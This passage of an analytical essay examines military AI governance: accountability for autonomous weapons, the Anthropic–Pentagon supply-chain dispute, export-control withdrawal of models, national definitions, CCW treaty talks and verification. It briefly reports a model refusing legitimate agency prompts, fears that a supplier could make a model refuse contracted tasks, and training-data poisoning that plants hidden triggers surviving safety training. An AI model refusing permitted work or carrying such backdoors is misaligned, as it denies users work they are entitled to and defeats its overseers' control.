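A state that refuses to delegate can also lose legitimacy. Golda Meir resigned as Israel's prime minister in 1974, after a surprise attack by Egypt and Syria the previous October, even though an official inquiry had cleared her of direct responsibility. Citizens who lose relatives to a missile that an automatic defence would have stopped may be just as angry, and would have good reason to ask their government why it kept the system switched off.

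Elected leaders can also delegate openly. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates without a vote on each change, and most people do not think this is undemocratic. The law gives the bank a published goal, its officials testify, and parliament can take the power back. A parliament could similarly vote on when a ship's guns may fire automatically, review the results every year and withdraw permission. This would be far more democratic than Eisenhower's secret instructions on nuclear weapons, even though those instructions delegated only to people. The comparison is limited because anyone can look up the inflation rate, while the armed forces control most of the evidence about how their weapons perform.

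Chains of command made up entirely of people have often escaped scrutiny too. In 1969 and 1970, American bombers flew more than 3,800 secret missions over Cambodia, and the military falsified records to hide them from Congress. Most members learned of the campaign only in 1973, after Major Hal Knight, who had destroyed records at a radar site in Vietnam, wrote to a senator. Automatic logs would have been harder to destroy, but automating Knight's job would have removed the person who exposed the campaign.

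The record so far also does not show that AI makes up for weaker scrutiny by protecting civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced civilian harm, which rose after its introduction. This does not prove that AI caused the rise, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year the Maven project began.

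### What citizens accept

The largest international survey on autonomous weapons dates from late 2020, when the polling company Ipsos asked nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. 62% opposed their use in war, 21% supported it and the rest were unsure. Of those opposed, 66% said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable. This is fairly direct evidence that many citizens mind when nobody answers for the use of force, though the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, commissioned the survey.

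Public opposition to autonomous weapons depends on the circumstances. In experiments Horowitz published in 2016, Americans were more willing to accept these weapons after reading that other countries were developing them or that they would protect American troops. People are also more comfortable with human-controlled drones. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of Americans approved of US drone strikes against extremists in countries such as Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and 35% disapproved.

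Disapproval in a survey may have no political consequences. The Stimson Center cites research finding that American voters do not punish politicians at the ballot box for anti-democratic actions, even when they oppose those actions. A government might therefore deploy weapons that most of its citizens dislike and lose few votes, at least until something goes badly wrong. It might also misread the Ipsos result as a rejection of every autonomous system. Ipsos asked about war in general, and some who answered "oppose" might welcome an automatic gun on a ship where their daughter was serving.

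## Who is in control when a company or foreign state supplies the AI?

Voters can hold a government to account for how it uses AI in war, but the government may not control everything the AI does. Armed forces get most of their advanced AI models from a few companies. These companies can influence military decisions without giving orders or meaning any harm.

### How a supplier influences decisions

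Usage terms are the most visible influence. They are contractual promises about what the customer will not do with the model, and they do not physically prevent any use. The company can prevent some uses by training the model to refuse certain requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but an air defence crew could not wait for a fix during an attack.

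Updates can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. A company might release a new version because it writes better code, and the new version might also rank possible targets differently.

A supplier's control over a model after delivery depends on who hosts it. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change it, limit it or switch it off. The court found that Anthropic could not do any of this to the Claude models inside the Pentagon's systems, or see what users typed into them. The Pentagon also tests each new model before using it.

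A supplier that can withdraw access may not need to, because the possibility alone strengthens its position in negotiations. Governments sometimes accept a supplier's limits because the alternative works badly. Roberts (2024) gives the example of Covid contact tracing. Apple and Google designed their phone software so that health authorities could not build central databases of infections. Britain and Germany adopted the software after struggling to make their own apps work, while France refused and built a separate app.

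### Six parts of decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep authority over decisions that AI supports, even when a company supplies the model. The paper divides it into six parts. For each part, the table gives an invented example of a state losing it while a person still approves every strike.

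| Part | What the state should control | How the state could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The army bars the use of guesses about identity in targeting, but the supplier's target score includes them. |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer handles each task | The supplier's software sends unclear radar tracks to a cheaper model instead of a specialist. |
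| Version | When a model changes, and whether to change it back | An overnight update replaces the model that the army tested. |
| Constraint | Refusals, thresholds and permitted uses | The model refuses to analyse images of a border town, so a missile launcher there never reaches the target list. |
| Audit | Logs and the means to review them | After a mistaken strike, only the supplier can find out why the model recommended it. |
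| Action | Who gives final approval | The person who approves is the supplier's technician, following company instructions. |

In the first four cases, an officer could conscientiously approve every strike without noticing a problem. The missing launcher is probably the hardest to notice, because it never appears as a target for anyone to question.

Wei and Shu's remedy is state-owned software that sits between the model and any action. It would choose which model handles a task, apply the state's own limits, keep the logs and switch to another model if a supplier withdrew. The design is conceptual, and switching would be difficult. A navy that needed 30,000 encounters to test one classifier would also have to test the replacement, preferably before the replacement was needed. Keeping an old version of a model avoids unexpected changes, but any faults in that version remain.

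They also say that a model's output should never trigger force directly. That rule suits software that recommends targets to a headquarters, but not a last-second missile defence. In that case, the state would have to take responsibility for the limits set beforehand.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the military terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

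In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, concerning lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, so the dispute was mainly about who had the right to rule these uses out.

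On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Amodei three days to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a company from sensitive systems. The court later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

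Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude. The war with Iran began on 28 February, and Maven was reportedly still running Claude.

Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next day one of his under secretaries, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued in California over one designation and in Washington, D.C., over the other.

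The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case concerns sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with the company. The ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

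The appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court decided the case under a 2018 law that covers manipulation by anyone, not only by an adversary, so the courts could disagree about the designations without contradicting each other on the statutes. They do conflict on the Constitution, because the appeals court found that Hegseth had also stayed within constitutional limits (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

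On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In mid-November the case was still open, and the Pentagon could keep excluding Claude. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

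### Who may set limits on lethal force?

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. A company that decides which lawful operations its model may support shares control of the army, but Americans cannot vote Amodei out as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier becoming critical to a mission while still reserving control over lawful uses.

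At the hearing in May, Katsas also worried that even if Anthropic cannot alter the Pentagon's current model, the Pentagon will soon need a newer one trained by Anthropic (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The Pentagon can test that model before using it, but tests may not reveal every task it would refuse.

Michael also said that Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time for permission to make an exception to its limits. A general who had to call a company during an attack would have lost some control. But the call would have been needed only for uses that the limits prohibited, and the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

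Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell a product for a particular use is different from commanding an army. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch suppliers. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer how a product fails. American law largely shields defence suppliers from victims' lawsuits, so the limits a company sets on the use of its products are one of the few ways it takes responsibility for what it sells.

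The strength of each argument depends on how easily the government can buy elsewhere. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, which makes it hard to call Anthropic's refusal a veto. The government's case would be much stronger if only one company could supply what the country needed, or if a supplier could impose new limits during a war. Even then, needing the product would not justify punishing the company for criticism.

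"All lawful uses" is also less democratic than it sounds if the executive writes many of the rules. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is a directive, which Trump ordered it to rewrite in June. Roberts argues that control over technology becomes legitimate authority only if the people it affects consent, either through a say in decisions or because the results serve them. By that standard, neither Amodei nor Hegseth should have final authority over autonomous killing. A legislature has a better claim, because its members debate in public and voters can replace them.

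### The June 2026 withdrawal

The US government cut off Anthropic's foreign customers three months after objecting to the company's limits on the government's decisions. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from other users, so it switched both models off for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*).

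The government reportedly acted because a way around the models' safeguards had exposed their ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. On 26 June it exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Foreign users regained access to Fable on 1 July, after 19 days without it, with tighter safeguards in place.

According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators considered this the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model rather than shipments of chips or copies of a model. Allied governments received no warning and at first no exemption. Customers who used the models through other companies' cloud platforms also lost access. A contract with Anthropic could not have protected customers much, because the company was obeying the law.

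A military cyber team that relied on a withdrawn model to sort its alarms would suddenly have to check them all by hand, and 19 days is a long time to do that. But the order could not have switched off an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its learned parameters, if the team already had a copy on its own computers.

This was one case, and the government partly reversed it within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski also acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. But governments tend to reuse powers that have worked, and China could restrict its companies' models in the same way. Together, the two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI.

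### What can dependent states do?

A state that does not produce such models has five main options. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates and examples, so they are not directly comparable.

| Option | Cost | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Train an advanced model nationally | $1–3 billion per model by late 2027, plus $3–5 billion for 100,000 chips | Imported chips and scarce researchers |
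| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus under $10 million to adapt each model | Foreign developers, for newer models |
| Use several suppliers | No estimate | The suppliers' governments |
| Pool capacity with allies | The EU aims to raise €200 billion | Partners' consent and imported chips |
| Negotiate guaranteed access | Mainly political concessions | The other state keeping its promise |

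National development is the most expensive option, and a state would have to keep paying. The cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that spent $1 billion on a leading model today would have to spend about $43 billion on one in three years, although growth may be slowing. Matching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, because the computing required halves about every eight months, falling to an eighth in two years. A determined state can therefore match older models at a reasonable price, but its enemies may have newer ones.

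Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing, but it is not trying to match the leaders in AI. A leading company's training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much power as the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which draws about 5 megawatts.

Open-weight models are the most cost-effective protection against a supplier withdrawing access. The British and American governments tested a Chinese one, Kimi K3, in July 2026. On a simulated 32-step intrusion, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all the steps in one attempt in ten. It could probably do much of the routine defence work, such as sorting alarms. But on a harder test of exploiting flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of 41 tasks. Its developer recommends at least 64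 specialised chips to run it, so a ministry without the hardware could not use a downloaded copy.

A second supplier helps less if one government can cut off both. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Washington blocks all American suppliers during a crisis, and a separate 5% chance that any one supplier fails for its own reasons. A state with one American supplier has an 8.8% chance of losing access. With two, the chance is

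$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.042$$

or about 4.2%. If the state instead backs up one American supplier with an open-weight model on its own computers, which also has a 5% chance of failing, it loses both only 0.44% of the time. The backup may be a weaker model, but it is there when the state needs it.

Pooling lets small states share hardware that none could afford alone. But allies under the same attack would all want it at once, so they would have to agree beforehand who goes first. An agreement guaranteeing access could give a state the best models and require the supplier to publish its criteria for any restriction and give advance notice. But such access can require major concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for access to American technology. Promises between allies may also not be enough. Europe built its own satellite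 navigation system despite its alliance with the United States, partly because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using advanced foreign models in normal times, keeping locally stored open-weight models as a fallback, and regularly practising switching between them. This seems right for most states. They add that a country with little money would almost certainly get more protection from basic cyber security than from training a model.

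### Owning the model

If the navy stopped buying the classifier for its patrol drone and had government engineers train one, no company could change it, restrict its use or take it away. But the new classifier might still mistake wet metal crates in fog for an explosive boat, and the engineers might be no better than a supplier at predicting that mistake. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Switching to a state-owned model would therefore remove only the Pentagon's doubts about the supplier, and its doubts about the AI would remain.

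A government that trains its own model also has to protect it. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) cites research showing that an attacker could have corrupted parts of the datasets used to train major models for as little as $60. A model trained on corrupted data may behave normally until a particular trigger appears, and safety training may fail to remove the hidden behaviour. Thieves who copy the model can take their time searching it for weaknesses.

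Government ownership can help investigators, because a supplier can no longer withhold the model or its training data as trade secrets. But the government can still classify both, and the people who used the model have no new duty to explain what they did with it. Citizens may even learn less than they would if a company owned the model. Americans heard about the argument over autonomous weapons partly because Anthropic was outside the government and could refuse in public. An engineer in a state laboratory who raised the same objection might be breaking the law by telling anyone.

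## Can national rules and international agreements ease the conflict?

The owner of an AI model controls who can change it, but governments decide what an army may do with it, through national policies and, much less often, treaties. The main military powers all endorse some form of human control or judgement over autonomous weapons, but they interpret it so differently that their agreement restrains them very little.

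### What national policies require

The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that these weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a human in the loop. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that the United States deliberately keeps "appropriate" flexible because the judgement needed varies with the weapon and the mission. A system defending against a heavy drone attack may need less human input than an attack drone over a city.

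The directive's firmest requirements are procedural. The armed forces must test each weapon realistically and have lawyers review it, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from missiles is exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive that review for other weapons in an emergency. The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, including those that target people.

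President Trump's June 2026 order gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Xinhua reporter 谭 (2026) writes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* ("US and Russia reported to have weakened safety clauses in UN talks on AI weapons") that the Pentagon had published no new version by late September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that in December the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

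China proposed in 2022 that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It listed five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, no human controls them at any stage, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want to buy.

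Russia also calls human control important but wants each state to choose its own forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Britain promised in 2022 to keep "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American standard. Ukraine has the strongest reasons of the five to relax its rule, but its defence ministry requires a person to verify each target, which is probably the strictest rule among them.

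The European Union can refuse to fund certain weapons, although it does not decide which ones its members' armies buy. Its European Defence Fund, which awarded €1.07 billion to 57 projects in April 2026, excludes weapons that select and engage people as targets without meaningful human control, according to CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). A member state can still develop such a weapon with its own money. The condition also does not cover cyber defence, and the fund supports a project called AIDA to build cyber agents that can act autonomously.

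### One weapon, several definitions

A government can promise human control and still field almost any weapon if it defines autonomy narrowly enough. For years, under British doctrine, a system counted as autonomous only if it could understand a commander's higher-level intent. No weapon could do that, so Britain could truthfully say it had no autonomous weapons. A House of Lords committee criticised the definition in 2018 as out of step with those of most other governments.

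The American definition is much broader. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching. If a person has selected the target, the weapon is only semi-autonomous. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating these definitions because the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what they cover.

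The UN expert group on autonomous weapons spent years on its own definition. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's official draft from December 2025, described a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. On the last day of the talks in September 2026, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the final version applies to systems based on what they can do, not what their designers intended. According to the United Nations transcript, a weapon can fall outside the definition if military personnel have picked out the particular enemy formation it attacks. A weapon that receives only a category, such as "tanks", and finds its own targets falls inside.

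Applied to weapons described earlier, the definitions give roughly these results:

| Weapon | United States | China | UN expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Acceptable, because the crew can stop it | Inside the definition |
| FPV drone finishing an attack on a target its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | Acceptable | Outside the definition |
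| Drones near Bakhmut, as Kokhanovskyy described them | Autonomous, and subject to senior review | Probably not "unacceptable" unless they also learned by themselves | Inside the definition |

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify. Its operators reportedly chose the petrol station, and its software chose a tank there. Russia could argue that people had selected a specific group of targets, the tanks at that station, but a critic could reply that "propane tanks" is a category.

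### The Red Cross proposal

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed two bans. One would cover weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which would probably include weapons that keep learning in the field. The other would cover autonomous weapons that target people.

States could keep the remaining autonomous weapons but limit their use. The weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships, and only where no civilians are present. States would also have to limit how long, how widely and how often the weapons attack, and ensure that a person can supervise them and switch them off.

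The proposal would allow a Phalanx gun to fire at a missile but would ban the drones near Bakhmut. It might allow the port's patrol drone if the navy closed the water to fishing and kept an operator free to watch. It therefore permits autonomy mainly where short warning makes it most necessary, and bans it where forces could usually wait for a human decision.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would deprive some armies of a real advantage. A state with few soldiers might want such weapons to hold a trench against infantry when radio links are jammed. The ban would also save fewer lives than it may seem to, since it would still allow a weapon to attack a tank with a crew inside. The requirement that weapons be "sufficiently" predictable has no agreed numerical threshold. A navy could call its drone predictable after 30,000 encounters without a wrongful attack, although an enemy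 using metal reflectors could still make it fail half the time.

### The expert report of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the parties asked the expert group to agree on "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate from the group's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among the supporters by August.

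Human control was among the hardest subjects. The Lieber Institute reports that in March the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The two phrases could lead to different rules, because someone can use good judgement in launching a weapon that nobody can control afterwards.

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. He had removed a paragraph because some states would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted the deletion, and Switzerland called what remained a "minimum substantive basis", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's session.

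More deletions followed on the last day. According to 谭, a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks found that American and Russian diplomats had pushed to remove several safeguards. The deleted passages required systems to work predictably and reliably, asked states to consider ethics, and provided for human review of AI-identified targets before a strike. The meeting was closed to the public, and each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

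The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. By the chair's account, the report still requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that states comply with the law of war, and requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read this as requiring constant human control or creating any new legal standard. Austria said the result was well below its expectations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report incomplete but a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

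The American deletions are odd because, as 谭 notes, the deleted passages resemble several provisions of Directive 3000.09. A likely explanation is that the Pentagon can rewrite a directive at any time, whereas other states could cite an agreed international text as evidence of a legal duty. Türkiye openly voiced this concern and denied that the report reflected law binding on every state.

### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

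The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to make the next decision. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft treaty in 2027. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 2028 instead, with 15 days of negotiation each year (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons.

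A clear majority initially supported Schialer's plan. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how it was weakened in the closed meetings that followed. A "protocol", which would bind the states that joined it, became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

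Løvold plainly favours a treaty, but Jurist reports the same outcome. The expert group will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Any party can block that choice too. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that there was no clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

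Supporters of a binding treaty argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Austria also fears that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions, because it holds that existing law fully applies and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States prefers voluntary norms and wants more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons. It also argues that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who have none.

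Existing law does apply, but clearer rules could still be useful. If the law already requires human judgement before an attack, a treaty that specified how much would add relatively little burden for a law-abiding army. The argument about unrestrained enemies is stronger. A treaty would address this concern only if those enemies joined and others could tell whether they were complying.

The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines in 1997. More than 160 states joined that treaty, but not the United States, Russia or China. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave, because they feared facing a Russian army that had mines when they had none.

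### Why restraint is hard

Suppose states A and B each choose whether to field drones that autonomously hunt soldiers. Both like mutual restraint best, but each does worst if it alone shows restraint. In the table, A's payoff comes first and higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deploys** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to hold back, A should do the same, since 4 beats 3. If A expects B to deploy, A should deploy, since 2 beats 0. Let *q* be A's confidence that B will hold back. Holding back is the better choice for A when

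$$4q > 3q + 2(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

So A deploys unless it is more than 67% sure that B will hold back. B reasons the same way, so both can end up with a payoff of 2 although each wanted 4.

Now suppose inspections give each side a chance *d* of discovering the other's deployment early enough to match it. A state that cheats and is found out gets 2 instead of 3, and the state it tried to cheat gets 2 instead of 0. Holding back is then better when

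$$4q + 2d(1-q) > (3-d)q + 2(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q > \frac{2(1-d)}{3-d}$$

With an 80% chance of discovery, A needs to be only 18% confident in B, because verification makes trusting B less dangerous even though it doesn't make B more trustworthy.

Some states may prefer to be the only one with the weapon. If A values that outcome at 5, then without inspections it deploys the weapon regardless of what it expects B to do. With inspections, cheating while B holds back is worth 5 − 3*d* to A on average, where *d* is the chance of discovery. A therefore does better by holding back too once *d* exceeds one in three.

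The model leaves out two difficulties. To match a deployment quickly, A has to keep its own version almost ready, which would alarm B's inspectors. Inspectors can also accuse an innocent state. If the chance of this is 10% each year, and a false accusation ends the agreement, the agreement has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

### What could inspectors check?

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and watch engineers cut them up. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors have much less to count with autonomous software, because an army can copy it onto thousands of existing drones.

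An update or a changed setting can also remove the requirement for a human to approve a drone's attacks. To enforce a rule about use, inspectors would therefore need to know how the drone behaved in battle. A rule about capability might instead be too broad, covering every drone whose software could attack without approval, even those whose crews always approve attacks first.

Access to the code would help, but Türkiye rejects any duty to share source code or training data. States have military as well as commercial reasons to refuse, since an enemy who studied a classifier could look for images that fool it. Even full access might not show what a system would do. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that simulations and trials show only part of how AI systems perform, and that the systems' opacity makes the sources of failure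 hard to find.

Outsiders can see some signs of whether people control an army's drones. A long-range attack drone with no antenna for contact with an operator cannot be under a person's control during the attack, though it may be flying to fixed coordinates. If a few operators attack hundreds of moving targets in an hour, they are probably not choosing each one carefully. Exercises, training manuals and purchasing records can also show how an army plans to use its drones. An army could cheat by fitting antennas it doesn't use or listing operators who don't exist, but it would have to keep many more people quiet.

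Physical limits are easier to check than human control. Inspectors can measure a drone's battery or fuel tank, which limits how long it can search, and see whether its warhead is designed to pierce armour or scatter fragments among people. Such inspections are better suited to checking the ICRC's proposed limits on duration and area than its proposed ban on targeting people, because an armour-piercing warhead can also kill a soldier.

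States could also give a neutral body the digital fingerprint of each version of a drone's software and reveal the software only after a disputed strike. Investigators could then confirm that the state had not changed the software since submitting the fingerprint. They would still need the wreckage or a trustworthy log to show that the drone had been running that version. Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear launches are at least as hard to check.

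### Timmers's three strategies

Without a reliable treaty, a state can still try to reduce its need for autonomous defence. Timmers proposed three strategies for a different purpose, protecting sovereignty, but they also help here, to very different degrees: risk management, partnerships with trusted countries, and global common goods.

Risk management can increase or reduce the need for autonomy. Timmers expects it to rely on AI to detect and respond to attacks, which leads towards machines that act alone. But it also includes resilience, which limits the damage while a person decides how to respond. Examples are a segmented network, a hospital with a week of generator fuel and an airfield with concrete shelters. Resilience is the most dependable of the measures here because a state can build it without anyone else's consent and it keeps working if a rival cheats, but it helps much less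 when a missile is a few seconds from a ship.

Timmers also counts international norms as risk management, such as promises not to attack each other's critical infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on states to follow a set of norms that included this one. On the same day, hackers caused the blackout in Ukraine, where crews had to restore power by hand. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Such a norm may still make it easier to blame and punish an attacker, but grid operators could not safely rely on it and switch off a defence.

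Trusted partners can give one another more time. NATO members, for example, share a fleet of radar aircraft that few could afford to operate alone. Allies can also share interceptors, so that a commander can fire early at a doubtful target and still have some left. They could also agree on common limits for autonomous weapons and give each other more access to tests than rivals would. But those limits would not bind the states outside the partnership whose missiles they must defend against. A partner can also withhold what it supplies, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026.

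Global common goods would reduce the need for defence most if they worked, because there would be fewer attacks to stop. Timmers's model is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Autonomous weapons differ from those chemicals because they offer a military advantage and leave no traces in the air that would reveal cheating. Such traces allowed scientists to discover in 2018 that emissions of a banned chemical were rising again, and later to locate the source of much of the increase in eastern China.

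The approach suits parts of cyberspace better. Timmers suggests protecting the internet's domain name system, which translates names into the addresses computers use. Attackers need this system as much as their victims do. Governments could also pay jointly to find and fix flaws in widely used open-source software. Each fix protects everyone who installs it, including rivals.
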